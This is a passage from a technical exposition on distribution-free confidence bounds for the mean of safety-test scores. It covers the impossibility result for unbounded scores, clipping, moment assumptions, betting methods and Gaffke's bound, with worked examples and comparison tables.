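4. A sample from G that contains no h is exactly like a sample from F, so U reaches m in at most a fraction η of such samples. Adding the samples that do contain h, the coverage of the rule under G is at most 2η.

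Because η can be arbitrarily small, the worst-case coverage is zero. Suppose a rule reports an upper bound of u after seeing 500 zeros. If one output in 100,000 scores 100,000 × (u + 1) and the rest score 0, the true mean is u + 1. A sample of 500 is all zeros 99.5% of the time, and the rule then reports u, which is too low. If the rule reported a larger bound, a larger rare score would make it fail in the same way.

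The argument fails for scores in [0, 1] because h cannot exceed 1, so a fraction ε of the outputs can raise the mean by at most ε. Raising it by 0.05 takes at least 5% of the outputs, and a sample of 500 would almost never miss them all.

The theorem also covers rules that use random numbers and rules that decide after each score whether to draw another, as long as they eventually stop. It implies that if a safety test approves unsafe systems with probability at most δ, whatever their score distribution, then it also approves every safe system with probability at most δ. This is because for each safe system there is an unsafe one whose samples are almost always indistinguishable from the safe one's. A tester could do as well by ignoring the data and approving each system at random with probability δ.

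The theorem shows that a certificate requires some assumption about the largest possible scores. It may well be true that no real system produces a score of 100,000 × (u + 1), but that is itself such an assumption.

### Clipping, squashing and counting

The simplest way to restore boundedness is *clipping*, which replaces every score above a cap c with c. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a valid bound on the mean of the clipped scores, which is a different quantity from the mean the tester set out to certify:

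μ = E[min(X, c)] + E[max(X − c, 0)].

In the example, clipping at 1 reduces the mean from 0.1 to 0.001. A bound of 0.055 holds for the clipped mean but not for the original one. Clipping discards the last term of the formula, the average excess over the cap.

Clipping high values is safe when the tester wants a lower bound on the mean, because this can only lower the mean. Suppose an assistant saves its users varying amounts of time, never less than zero. A tester can cap each saving at one hour, compute a lower confidence bound on the capped average, and correctly report that the true average is at least that high. For an upper bound on harm, the tester can safely raise very low scores to a fixed floor, which can only increase the mean. The scores then need a known upper limit but no lower limit.

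*Squashing* applies a smooth increasing function such as x/(1 + x), which turns every non-negative score into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 100 becomes 0.99, and the squashed mean in the example is 0.00099. Converting this mean back to the original scale gives about 0.00099, a hundredth of the true mean. The function flattens out as scores rise, so by Jensen's inequality the converted value never exceeds the true mean. Squashing can also reverse a comparison between two systems. A system that always scores 0.05 has half the true mean of the one in the example but a squashed mean 48 times as high.

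Either change is valid if the tester adopts the new score as the measure of harm and sets the threshold on the new scale. The units of a learned cost are arbitrary, so a squashed cost may be as good a measure as the raw one. A change is harder to justify when the score measures money or injuries, because a cap makes the worst accidents count the same as moderate ones.

A third option is to certify how often scores exceed a chosen level. The tester records a 1 for each output that scores above the level and a 0 for each of the rest, then uses the exact binomial bound, which is valid whatever the original distribution was. If the level is 1 and none of 500 outputs exceeds it, the tester can certify with 95% confidence that at most 0.6% of outputs do. This is correct in the example, where the true rate is 0.1%. Such a certificate is often easier to interpret than a mean, but it doesn't limit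 how bad the exceptions are. To derive a limit on the mean from it, the tester again needs a limit on the size of the large scores.

### Limits on the average size of large scores

A tester who cannot name a maximum may still know a limit B on the average p-th power of the scores, E[Xᵖ]. In the mixture argument, the rare score h then has to satisfy εhᵖ ≤ B, so it can raise the mean by at most

εh ≤ B^(1/p) · ε^(1 − 1/p).

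If p is greater than 1, this limit shrinks to zero along with ε, so outputs too rare to show up in a sample cannot move the mean far. *Asymptotic Optimality Theory of Confidence Intervals of the Mean* (Deep, Bassamboo and Juneja, 2025) studies intervals that have guaranteed coverage given a known bound on any moment above the first, and how narrow they can be as δ shrinks. If the number of scores grows more slowly than ln(1/δ), no method whose endpoints converge can narrow the interval at all.

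For p = 2 and non-negative scores, a bound follows in two lines. Since e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for every x ≥ 0, any positive λ gives

E[e^(−λX)] ≤ 1 − λμ + λ²B/2 ≤ exp( −λμ + λ²B/2 ).

The rest of Hoeffding's proof then applies with B in place of (b − a)²/4, and the bound is

U = X̄ + √( 2B ln(1/δ) / n ).

In the example, the average squared score is 10. A tester who knew this would get a bound of 0.35 from 500 scores of zero, compared with 5.5 from Hoeffding's inequality with the correct range. Hoeffding's bound is much larger because it allows for a variance of 2,500, the largest possible on [0, 100].

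A known bound B on the mean squared score also makes clipping safe. A score x exceeds a cap c by at most x²/(4c), because (x − 2c)² cannot be negative. The tester can therefore clip scores at c, bound the clipped mean, and add B/(4c) to cover what the clipping removed. Lowering the cap increases this added term, while raising it loosens the bound on the clipped mean. With the Chernoff bound and a cap of 20.5, a sample of 500 zeros gives an upper bound of 0.24 on the mean. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada, November 2026) uses a version of this correction that measures scores from the candidate mean.

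Scores that can also fall far below the mean need more care, because one very low score can drag the sample mean down and the bound with it. If the tester knows the variance and nothing else, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of 4.4 standard errors at δ = 0.05 and 31.6 at δ = 0.001. Catoni (2009), in *High confidence estimates of the mean of heavy-tailed real random variables*, avoids most of this cost by replacing the sample mean with an estimate that limits the influence of extreme scores. In its simplest form, it is

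θ = ( T(λX₁) + … + T(λXₙ) ) / (nλ), where T(x) = ½ ln[ (1 + x + x²/2) / (1 − x + x²/2) ].

When x is near zero, T(x) is almost equal to x, so ordinary scores count at close to full value. T(x) peaks at 0.88, when x is √2, and falls back toward zero as x increases further. It is also never less than −ln(1 − x + x²/2), so the two-line proof works for scores of either sign. With λ = √(2 ln(1/δ)/(nB)), the margin is still √(2B ln(1/δ)/n).

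A single score of 100 among 499 zeros raises the sample mean to 0.2 but Catoni's estimate to only 0.03, so the upper bound is 0.38 instead of 0.55. Catoni also repeats the calculation, centering the scores on the previous estimate each time, so the margin comes to depend on the variance instead of the average square. With 1,000 observations, the resulting estimate has a smaller worst-case error than the sample mean at confidence levels of about 94% or higher. At very high confidence levels, it is nearly as accurate as the sample mean would be with normal data.

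### A known limit on the kurtosis

Derumigny and colleagues assume a kurtosis limit K, which does not depend on the units of the scores. The variance can be anything, and the tester estimates it from the sample. The assumption limits how much of the variance can come from extreme scores. At most a fraction K/λ² can come from scores more than λ standard deviations from the mean, so with K = 9, at most 9% can come from scores more than ten standard deviations away. In the example, nearly all of the variance comes from scores about 32 standard deviations away.

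The interval allows for two errors. First, the sample may understate the variance. For any a > 1, the average squared distance from the true mean falls below σ²/a with probability at most exp(−n(1 − 1/a)²/(2K)). Second, the normal approximation has an error, which a Berry–Esseen bound limits to 0.4690 K^(3/4)/√n. The method adds allowances for both errors to the probability used to find the normal quantile, then widens the interval by a further factor of about √a. If the adjusted probability gets too close to 1, the interval becomes the whole real line.

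With K = 9 and the default choice of a, a two-sided 90% interval is 44% wider than the usual normal interval at n = 5,000 and 28% wider at n = 10,000. With 1,000 scores, the highest confidence level that gives a finite interval is about 74%. A 99% interval requires more than 100,000 scores.

Derumigny and colleagues simulated 20,000 samples of exponential data, which have a kurtosis of exactly 9, at several sample sizes. Their nominal 90% interval covered the true mean 98.1% of the time at n = 5,000 and 92.0% at n = 200,000. The ordinary normal interval covered it about 90% of the time at every sample size, partly because skewness errors on the two sides cancel. The guarantee also applies to both sides combined, so the upper end of a 90% interval could fall below the true mean more than 5% of the time. A tester who needs an upper bound at δ = 0.05 can safely use the upper end of a 95% interval.

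A kurtosis limit works poorly when failures are rare. For pass-or-fail scores, setting K = 9 amounts to assuming that the failure rate is between 9.2% and 90.8%, but a safe system should fail less often than that. The scores in the example have a kurtosis of about 1,000. If K is set to that value, a 95% interval using the Berry–Esseen limit above is infinite until the tester has about 11 million scores.

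### A known moment above the second

Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada assume a limit on the size of the deviations X − μ themselves, so the tester has to know either a sub-Gaussian variance proxy s² or a limit on E|X − μ|ᵖ for some p > 2. They point out that a kurtosis limit doesn't limit the moments themselves, and that a sub-Gaussian proxy doesn't limit the kurtosis. Pass-or-fail scores, for example, always have a proxy of at most 1/4, but their kurtosis grows without limit as failures become rarer.

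Hoeffding's proof subtracts a fixed worst-case charge from the exponent for every score. The new method subtracts the squared deviation that actually occurred, using an inequality that holds for every real u:

e^(u − u²/2) ≤ 1 + u + |u|³/3.

Set u = λ(X − μ) and take expected values. The linear term disappears because X − μ has mean 0, which leaves

E[ e^(u − u²/2) ] ≤ 1 + |λ|³ E|X − μ|³ / 3.

Subtracting a further term, |λ|³ E|X − μ|³/3, from the exponent brings the expected value down to at most 1, and Markov's inequality then gives the guarantee. The known constant appears only in this cubic term. The best λ is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so over n scores the squared terms add up to a roughly constant amount, while the cubic terms add up to a total that shrinks like 1/√n. A looser constant therefore matters less as n grows. If the tester knows only a moment of order p between 2 and 3,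 the total subtracted is proportional to n^(1 − p/2), which shrinks only because p is above 2.

The squared deviations depend on the unknown μ. With a sub-Gaussian proxy, the method can measure them from running sample means instead of μ, with a small penalty. With only a moment limit it can't, because all n scores might be the same enormous value, and the sample would then show no spread. Such a sample is extremely unlikely, but the exponential of its sum can be large enough to outweigh the low probability. The method therefore starts with a wide interval from Chebyshev's inequality, which rules out distant values of μ, and then solves a quadratic equation for the final interval. Both versions use the first √n scores only to choose λ and related settings.

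This construction still has the √(2 ln(2/δ)) multiplier of exponential methods, so Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada combine it with a second construction that reaches the normal multiplier in the limit. The second construction tracks the probability that a normally distributed sum, starting from the current total, would end beyond the cutoff, and adds an allowance for the error at each step. The reported interval uses the smaller of the two margins.

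They simulated the sub-Gaussian version with 5,000 samples for each distribution and sample size, always supplying s = 1. The table gives the average width of the 95% interval divided by the width of the standard sub-Gaussian interval, which uses s in place of the true standard deviation.

| Scores | Relative width, n = 1,000 | Relative width, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
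| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Two values, one with probability 10%, standard deviation 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1.18 | 1.12 |

The method narrows the interval when the supplied constant is too large and widens it slightly when the constant is exactly right. With 100 scores, the relative widths ran from 0.97 to 1.41, so the method helps very little. The intervals are also cautious, with coverage of at least 99.7% at the nominal 95% level. In 450,000 simulated intervals, the construction that reaches the normal multiplier never gave the smaller margin. For 10,000 normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.25, the interval is still about 2.6 times as wide as the usual normal interval.

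Clipping with a charge did better in a smaller experiment. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada combined it with Norbert Gaffke's bound for non-negative quantities and used 120 samples per setting. For normal scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, the relative width was 0.70 at n = 100 and 0.45 at n = 1,000. This method needs independent scores, whereas the others allow each score to depend on earlier ones as long as its expected value stays at μ.

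### The constant has to come from outside the sample

Each of these methods replaces the range with another number that the tester must know before seeing the data. In the example, E|X − μ|³ is 997. If the tester supplies 1,000 as the bound, the moment version of the new method gives a 95% interval with an upper end of 0.62 after 500 zeros. A tester who believes that the scores lie in [0, 1] might supply 1, which would be large enough if they did. The upper end would then be 0.062, well below the true mean of 0.1, and the certificate would fail just as it did with the wrong range.

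Estimating the constant from the sample brings back the original problem. Chen notes that the theorem of Bahadur and Savage extends to the variance and to the largest possible score. For either quantity, no upper limit computed from the data is guaranteed even a small probability of being correct. Derumigny and colleagues suggest multiplying an estimated kurtosis by 1 + M/√n, where M is a positive constant, to allow for sampling error. If all 500 scores are zero, the estimated kurtosis is 0/0, which is undefined, so this correction can't be applied.

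A tester may be able to estimate the mean score accurately without being able to certify it. Catoni shows that an estimator can adapt to an unknown variance and still be accurate, but that the tester then cannot compute an interval from the data, because the size of the error depends on that variance.

The most dependable bounds are limits that the system's designers enforce. If an agent pays from an account that holds $100 and cannot borrow, no run can lose more than $100, whatever the test sample contained. The limit then applies to the actual loss as well as the recorded score, provided users run the agent with the same kind of account.

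## Can a bound be as tight as the t-test and assume only boundedness?

Since July 2026, there has been a bound that assumes only boundedness and is as tight as the t-test's in large samples. In small samples, the best such bound is usually looser than the t-test's but much tighter than Hoeffding's, whose margin depends on nothing about the scores except their range. Statisticians have found several ways to use the spread and shape of the sample without giving up guaranteed coverage. Below, the scores are independent and lie in [0, 1].

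### Anderson's band

The *distribution function* F(x) is the share of outputs that score at most x. For scores in [0, 1], the mean equals 1 minus the area under F, so a lower limit on F gives an upper limit on the mean. In 1969 T. W. Anderson turned this fact into a confidence bound. A tester can estimate F(x) by the share of the sample at or below x, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error. For δ up to 0.5, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share is too high by at most

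ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

at every x simultaneously. This is the same number as Hoeffding's margin. The tester lowers the observed curve by ε, stopping at 0, and reports the mean of the distribution that has the lowered curve.

Lowering the curve by ε has the same effect on the mean as raising the lowest fraction ε of the scores to 1. With 100 scores and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.122, so the lowest 12.2% of the scores become 1. If the scores in example A follow a normal curve, the lowest 12.2% average about 0.135. Raising them to 1 adds 0.122 × 0.865 = 0.106 to the sample mean, which gives a bound of 0.406. In example B, raising the lowest scores adds the full 0.122, the same as Hoeffding's margin.

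Learned-Miller and Thomas show that Anderson's bound is never looser than Hoeffding's. The gain is often small, though, because the height of the band depends only on n and δ, so the band does not narrow when the scores vary little. In large samples, the lowest fraction ε of the scores lies close to the minimum possible score. The margin is then about ε times the distance from that minimum to 1, even if scores rarely come near either end.

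### Using the sample variance

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, gave a bound that does adapt to the variance. For scores in [a, b], it is

U = X̄ + s √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7(b − a) ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) ).

It combines two inequalities. One limits the error of the sample mean when the variance is known, and the other limits how far the sample variance can fall below the true variance. Each may fail with probability δ/2, which is why the formula contains 2/δ. The range appears only in the last term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

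With 100 scores, the last term is still large. In example A, the standard deviation term contributes 0.027 to the margin and the range term contributes 0.087, so the bound is 0.414, only slightly below Hoeffding's 0.422. With 1,000 scores of the same mean and standard deviation, each term is about 0.009 and the bound is 0.317, compared with Hoeffding's 0.339.

For scores in [0, 1] at δ = 0.05, the *empirical Bernstein* bound is looser than Hoeffding's in the following cases:

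| Scores in the sample | Looser than Hoeffding's when |
|---|---|
| 51 or fewer | always |
| 100 | s is above 0.13 |
| 1,000 | s is above 0.35 |
| 10,000 | s is above 0.42 |
| any number | s is above 0.45 |

Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, report that Anderson's bound is usually much tighter in practice than the empirical Bernstein bound, except when the sample is large and its variance is tiny compared with the range.

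Even in very large samples, the empirical Bernstein margin is 2.72 standard errors at δ = 0.05, compared with 1.645 for the t-test. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) calculates that the even split of δ makes the margin 11% wider than necessary. Giving the variance estimate a share of δ that shrinks as n grows reduces the margin to 2.45 standard errors, the same multiple that Hoeffding's exponential method produces.

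### Betting against a candidate mean

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derived tighter bounds from an imaginary game. To test a candidate mean m, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the scores will average less than m. Before seeing each score X, the gambler picks a bet size λ between 0 and 1/(1 − m), and the score then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

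1 + λ(m − X).

If the true mean is m or higher, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so the expected final wealth is at most $1. By Markov's inequality, the gambler finishes with $20 or more at most 5% of the time. The tester rejects every m against which the gambler would finish with at least 1/δ dollars, and the largest remaining m is a valid upper confidence bound.

The simplest strategy is to make the largest permitted bet every time. The multiplier is then (1 − X)/(1 − m), and solving for the m at which wealth reaches 1/δ gives

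U = 1 − [ δ(1 − X₁)(1 − X₂) … (1 − Xₙ) ]^(1/n).

This bound has guaranteed coverage for every distribution on [0, 1]. It is 0.0295 in example B and 0.328 in example A, again assuming a normal curve. The example A value is already close to the t bound of 0.317. However, a single score of 1 makes the gambler lose everything, which raises the bound to 1 however low the other scores are. The bound also doesn't converge to the true mean. As n grows with scores like those in example A, it approaches 0.307, while the true mean is 0.300.

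Smaller bets avoid both problems. In large samples the best constant bet is about √(2 ln(1/δ)/(nv)), where v is the variance of the scores. The gambler doesn't know v but can estimate it from earlier scores, because the game stays fair as long as each bet depends only on those. *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) summarizes two constructions of this kind. One is an empirical Bernstein bound that updates its settings as the scores arrive, and the other tracks the gambler's wealth directly.

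Voráček and Orabona (2025) explain in *STaR-Bets* that Hoeffding's bound also comes from a betting strategy. The gambler keeps the same bet size throughout, without raising it to catch up after falling behind, and may lose the winnings by continuing to bet after reaching the target. In their method, the gambler recalculates the bet before every score, using the number of scores left and the factor by which wealth still has to grow. They prove that this change alone never loosens Hoeffding's bound and sometimes tightens it.

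Their full method, STaR-Bets, also estimates the variance. In one experiment with beta-distributed scores, the t-test gave tighter bounds than STaR-Bets, but its coverage was well below the nominal level, while STaR-Bets had close to nominal coverage. STaR-Bets gave tighter bounds than the method of Phan and colleagues in samples of 10 to 50, the sizes that method was designed for.

The bounds from betting methods generally depend on the order of the scores, so a tester must fix the order in advance. Trying several orders and keeping the lowest bound would void the guarantee. But like Hoeffding's inequality, betting methods remain valid when earlier scores influence later ones, as long as the expected score stays at μ.

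### Gaffke's bound

The tightest of the older proposals takes four steps:

1. Add one score at the top of the range, here 1, to the n observed scores.
2. Draw n + 1 random weights that are non-negative and add up to 1, with every such combination equally likely. One way is to draw n + 1 independent exponential variables and divide each by their total.
3. Average the n + 1 scores using these weights.
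4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and report the 1 − δ quantile of the averages.

The set of possible weights is a *simplex*, and the uniform distribution over it is the Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1. Learned-Miller and Thomas found 10,000 repetitions adequate at δ = 0.05. With that many, simulation error typically shifts the effective δ by less than half a percentage point. A tester can avoid simulation error by computing the quantile numerically. Abraham provides Python and R packages that do this in under a millisecond when the scores take a few known values.

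The random weights stand in for probabilities the tester doesn't know. The n observed scores, once sorted, divide the range of possible scores into n + 1 gaps, including one below the lowest score and one above the highest. Each gap has some probability of containing a new score. If the scores are continuous, these probabilities vary from sample to sample exactly as the random weights do, whatever the score distribution. Moving all the probability in each gap to its upper end cannot lower the mean. The average of the observed scores and the added 1, weighted by the true gap probabilities, is therefore never below μ.

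The tester doesn't know the true gap probabilities, so the method draws them at random and takes a high quantile. This reasoning makes the bound plausible but doesn't prove it, because the true gap probabilities depend on the observed scores, while the method holds the scores fixed and redraws the probabilities independently.

The same picture shows why Gaffke's bound is never looser than Anderson's, again for δ up to 0.5. Anderson's lowered curve corresponds to one fixed, pessimistic set of weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the random weights give a curve that is nowhere below the lowered one, so the random average is no larger than Anderson's bound. The 1 − δ quantile of the average therefore cannot exceed Anderson's bound.

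### Pass-or-fail scores and the two examples

For pass-or-fail scores with k failures, the random average is the total weight on the k observed 1s and the added 1. That total has the same distribution as the (k + 1)-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. It exceeds p exactly when at most k of those numbers are p or less. The probability of this equals the probability that a system with failure rate p fails at most k times in n trials. The 1 − δ quantile is therefore the failure rate at which k or fewer failures have probability δ, which is the Clopper–Pearson bound. In example B it is 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.030.

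For other scores, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data*, give an approximation based on the n + 1 scores including the added 1. The bound is about their mean plus z times their standard deviation (dividing by n + 1), divided by √(n + 2), where z is the normal quantile. In example A, the added 1 raises the mean from 0.300 to 0.307 and the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.121. The bound is then

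0.307 + 1.645 × 0.121 / √102 = 0.327, or about 0.33.

The next table compares the bounds at δ = 0.05. Its middle column is for 1,000 scores with the same bell-shaped histogram as in example A.

| Bound | Example A | 1,000 scores like example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.422 | 0.339 | 0.122 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.414 | 0.317 | 0.087 |
| Anderson | 0.406 | 0.335 | 0.122 |
| Largest permitted bet | 0.328 | 0.309 | 0.030 |
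| Gaffke | 0.327 | 0.306 | 0.030 |
| Student's t | 0.317 | 0.305 | 0 |

In example A, Gaffke's margin is less than a quarter of Hoeffding's and about 1.6 times the t-test's. At a threshold of 0.35, the system would pass, as it does under the t-test. In example B, Gaffke's bound covers the true failure rate of 1%, which the t bound misses.

Gaffke's bound also protects against underestimating the mean of the more consistent system, whose scores cluster around 0.30 apart from the 1% that equal 1. When a sample contains no 1s, the t bound is about 0.303, below the true mean of 0.307, but Gaffke's is about 0.321. Nearly all of its margin above the sample mean comes from the added score, which represents severe failures that the sample may have missed.

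### From conjecture to theorem

Gaffke's *Three test statistics for a nonparametric one-sided hypothesis* (2005) introduced the statistic behind the bound as a way to test whether the mean of a non-negative variable is at most 1. Gaffke conjectured that the test was valid but did not prove it. Learned-Miller and Thomas rediscovered the bound in 2019, working from the distribution function, and learned of Gaffke's paper only after releasing their own. They proved coverage for scores that take only two values, one of them the top of the range. For other distributions they relied on simulations, which were consistent with the conjecture.

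In 2021 Phan and colleagues still listed Gaffke's bound as unproved, but they proved coverage for a related family. Their method starts with a rule for ranking samples, such as the mean of the squared scores. For each random set of weights, it finds the largest weighted average among all possible samples that rank no higher than the observed one, then takes the 1 − δ quantile of these maxima. The proof relies on this search, but the search also makes the bound looser. Because the observed sample is always one of the candidates, the result is never lower than Gaffke's bound. Their bound is also slower to compute, taking a few seconds for 50 scores.

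Vlassis and Thomas (2026), in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, settled the question on July 9, 2026, with an eight-page paper. Let Y₁, …, Yₙ be independent non-negative variables, each with mean at most 1, and let D₀, D₁, …, Dₙ be the random weights. With the Y values held fixed, define

K = Pr( Y₁D₁ + … + YₙDₙ ≤ 1 ).

The theorem is that Pr(K ≤ δ) ≤ δ for every δ between 0 and 1. When n = 1, the weight D₁ is uniform on [0, 1], so K = min(1, 1/Y₁) and the theorem is Markov's inequality. For larger n, it extends this inequality to several independent variables, using their individual values.

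Coverage follows quickly. Take Yᵢ = (1 − Xᵢ)/(1 − μ), which is non-negative and has mean 1. Let T be the random average in Gaffke's bound, including the added score of 1. Because the weights add up to 1,

1 − T = (1 − X₁)D₁ + … + (1 − Xₙ)Dₙ,

and so K is the probability that T ≥ μ. If the bound misses, μ lies above the 1 − δ quantile of T, which means that K ≤ δ. By the theorem, this happens with probability at most δ. (If μ = 1, every score is 1 and the bound cannot miss.)

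The argument uses the fact that 1 − X is never negative but doesn't use the lower end of the range, so a tester who knows the highest possible score needs no lower limit.

The theorem has stricter conditions than Hoeffding's inequality. It requires independent scores, so it does not cover prompts that a tester draws without replacement from a small pool. It also requires the scores to have a common mean, though their distributions may differ. If a tester takes 50 prompts from each of two categories with different mean scores, Hoeffding's inequality still bounds the average of the two means, but the theorem guarantees only that Gaffke's bound covers the smaller one. Drawing all 100 prompts at random from the combined pool avoids this problem because every score then has the same mean.

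### Widths and coverage in small samples

Abraham compared Student's interval with eight other two-sided 95% intervals on scores of 0, ½ or 1. The widths below are averages over the same 3,321 distributions.

| Interval | Lowest coverage, n = 30 | Mean width, n = 5 | Mean width, n = 10 | Mean width, n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 95.4% | 0.648 | 0.472 | 0.268 |
| Betting (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas) | 94.6% | 0.797 | 0.592 | 0.323 |
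| Anderson | 99.1% | 0.802 | 0.648 | 0.426 |
| Hoeffding | 99.1% | 0.878 | 0.728 | 0.470 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.847 |
| Student's t | 31.4% | 0.619 | 0.451 | 0.251 |
| Wald (normal multiplier) | 31.4% | 0.454 | 0.378 | 0.237 |
| Profile likelihood | 49.3% | 0.474 | 0.377 | 0.236 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0% | 0.490 | 0.377 | 0.234 |

The first five intervals have guaranteed coverage. Abraham attributes the betting interval's 94.6% coverage to approximations in the calculation. Gaffke's interval is the narrowest of the five at every sample size, and at n = 30 it is only 7% wider than Student's and 43% narrower than Hoeffding's. The empirical Bernstein interval spans the whole range at n = 5 and n = 10, so it is uninformative there. The Bayesian interval has zero coverage when every output scores 0, because its lower end is always above 0.

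These averages give equal weight to distributions spread over all combinations of the three values, and most of those distributions have a large variance, so the 7% figure is too optimistic for scores that vary little, as the 60% gap in example A shows. Some of Student's intervals are also narrow only because all the observed scores were equal, and those intervals are the most likely to be wrong.

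Ming and colleagues simulated a wider variety of scores. The table gives the average width of Gaffke's two-sided 95% interval, next to the width of a normal interval that uses the true standard deviation.

| Scores | Gaffke, n = 100 | Normal, n = 100 | Gaffke, n = 1,000 | Normal, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail, failure rate 10% | 0.127 | 0.118 | 0.0382 | 0.0372 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.122 | 0.113 | 0.0367 | 0.0358 |
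| Beta(2, 5), standard deviation 0.16 | 0.076 | 0.063 | 0.0209 | 0.0198 |
| Beta(20, 20), standard deviation 0.08 | 0.048 | 0.031 | 0.0109 | 0.0097 |

At n = 100, the interval is wider than the normal interval by 8% for the pass-or-fail and uniform scores and by up to 57% for the most concentrated scores. At n = 1,000, it is 3% to 13% wider. Coverage was also highest for the most concentrated scores. With 100 of them, the interval covered the true mean in all 250 simulated samples, so the guarantee made it wider than those scores required.

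The main competitor in these simulations was an interval by Austern and Mackey, which has guaranteed coverage and approaches the normal width as the sample size grows. It was between 1.18 and 4.4 times as wide as Gaffke's. In a separate comparison with STaR-Bets and other betting intervals, Gaffke's was the narrowest for all five distributions tested, although each plotted value was an average of only five samples.

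Some of these comparisons can be proved without simulation. Ming and colleagues note that Gaffke already knew his bound was at least as tight as the bound from any constant bet, even one chosen after seeing all the scores. Gaffke's bound is therefore at least as tight as the Chernoff bound, which is itself at least as tight as Hoeffding's. This follows because the logarithm of the multiplier 1 + λ(m − X) is concave in X, so for a given sample mean the gambler's wealth is smallest when every score is 0 or 1. In that worst case, the best constant bet gives the Chernoff bound.

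### Why the extra width disappears

Ming and colleagues proved that for any fixed distribution on [0, 1] with positive variance, the width of Gaffke's 95% interval approaches that of the usual normal interval as n grows. For the upper bound alone,

U = X̄ + z s/√n + a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/√n.

This is also the large-sample form of the t bound, yet Gaffke's bound never misses more than δ of the time and the t bound can. The difference lies in the remainder. In large samples of continuous scores with skewness γ, correcting the t bound for skewness would add about

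γσ(2z² + 1) / (6n).

When the sample is skewed, so is the random average in Gaffke's bound, and this raises its quantile by about γσ(2z² − 2)/(6n). That is less than the correction by γσ/(2n). The added score of 1 contributes a further (1 − μ)/n, which is at least twice this shortfall, because no score can be more than 1 − μ above the mean and so γσ is at most 1 − μ.

All these terms shrink as 1/n, while the main margin shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n. For scores like those in example A, Gaffke's margin is about 60% wider than the t-test's at n = 100, 16% wider at n = 1,000 and 5% wider at n = 10,000.

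Gaffke's bound converges to the t bound slowly when failures are rare. If a system fails once in n outputs on average, the standard error is about 1/n, the same order as the contribution of the added score. In a sample of zeros, the t margin is 0 and Gaffke's is about 3/n at δ = 0.05, however large n is. The two bounds agree in the limit only if the distribution stays fixed as n grows.

### Whether a valid bound could be tighter still

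Ming and colleagues also proved that Gaffke's test is *inadmissible* for two or more scores, meaning that some other valid test never gives a larger p-value and sometimes gives a smaller one. For two scores they found the best possible improvement, which lowers the p-value from 0.667 to 0.618 when the scores divided by the candidate mean are ½ and 2. For three or more scores, their improvement applies only when all but at most two of the scores exactly equal the candidate mean, so it doesn't give a generally tighter bound. Nobody has published a deterministic bound that is never looser than Gaffke's and noticeably tighter for ordinary samples.

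Using a slightly larger δ in the formula would not work either. Abraham found distributions for which the one-sided coverage is exactly the nominal level, so any increase in δ would break the guarantee for them.

Any confidence bound ranks the possible samples from the lowest bound to the highest. However, Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026) proved in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* that no valid bound with the same ranking as Gaffke's is tighter for any sample. A valid bound that improves on Gaffke's must therefore rank some samples differently, which is consistent with the inadmissibility result. Stated for upper bounds, the proof covers scores with a known maximum and no known minimum, so it leaves open whether a method could gain by also using the minimum.

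A newer betting method rivals Gaffke's bound in practice. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, started from the fact that a gambler loses nothing to Markov's inequality by always finishing with either exactly 1/δ dollars or nothing. They worked out how to bet toward that outcome if the total score were normally distributed. For a one-sided bound, let p be δ times the gambler's current wealth. With r scores still to come and an estimated variance v, the bet is

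λ = φ(z_p) / ( p √(rv) ),

where z_p is the p quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density, subject to the usual cap on λ. In the idealized normal game, p is the current probability that the most powerful test will end by rejecting the candidate mean. At δ = 0.05 the first bet is 2.06/√(nv), compared with 2.45/√(nv) for the best constant bet. The bets shrink toward zero as the gambler approaches the target and grow when the gambler falls behind.

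The resulting interval has guaranteed coverage and, for independent and identically distributed scores, approaches the normal width, which earlier betting intervals did not. In simulations of 99% intervals for nine distributions, the new interval was narrower than the STaR-Bets interval once n was large enough, and competitive with Gaffke's. Like other betting methods, it allows scores to depend on earlier ones. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas extended it to sampling without replacement, which the theorem behind Gaffke's bound does not cover.

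A randomized version is even tighter, and its interval is generally tighter than Gaffke's. The tester draws a number V uniformly between 0 and 1 and rejects a candidate mean if the gambler's final wealth reaches V/δ instead of 1/δ. Given the final wealth W, the probability of rejection is at most δW. When the candidate is the true mean, the expected value of W is at most 1, so the miss rate is still at most δ.

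With the randomized version, two testers with identical scores can report different bounds. A developer could also redraw V until the system passed, which would invalidate the guarantee. A certificate that uses this version therefore needs someone other than the developer to draw V once, or a public source of randomness that everyone agrees on beforehand.

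## Can the scores themselves show whether the assumptions hold?

A sample can disprove an assumption about the scores but cannot prove one, so testers have to show that the scores are bounded from the way they compute them. A pass-or-fail score is always 0 or 1 because the scoring code has no other output, and a probability lies in [0, 1] by definition. A judge model asked to rate answers from 0 to 100 could still reply "1,000", so the code that reads the ratings has to enforce the scale. Counting an invalid reply as 100, the most harmful rating, cannot understate the harm on that scale, but dropping the reply changes the average that the certificate covers.

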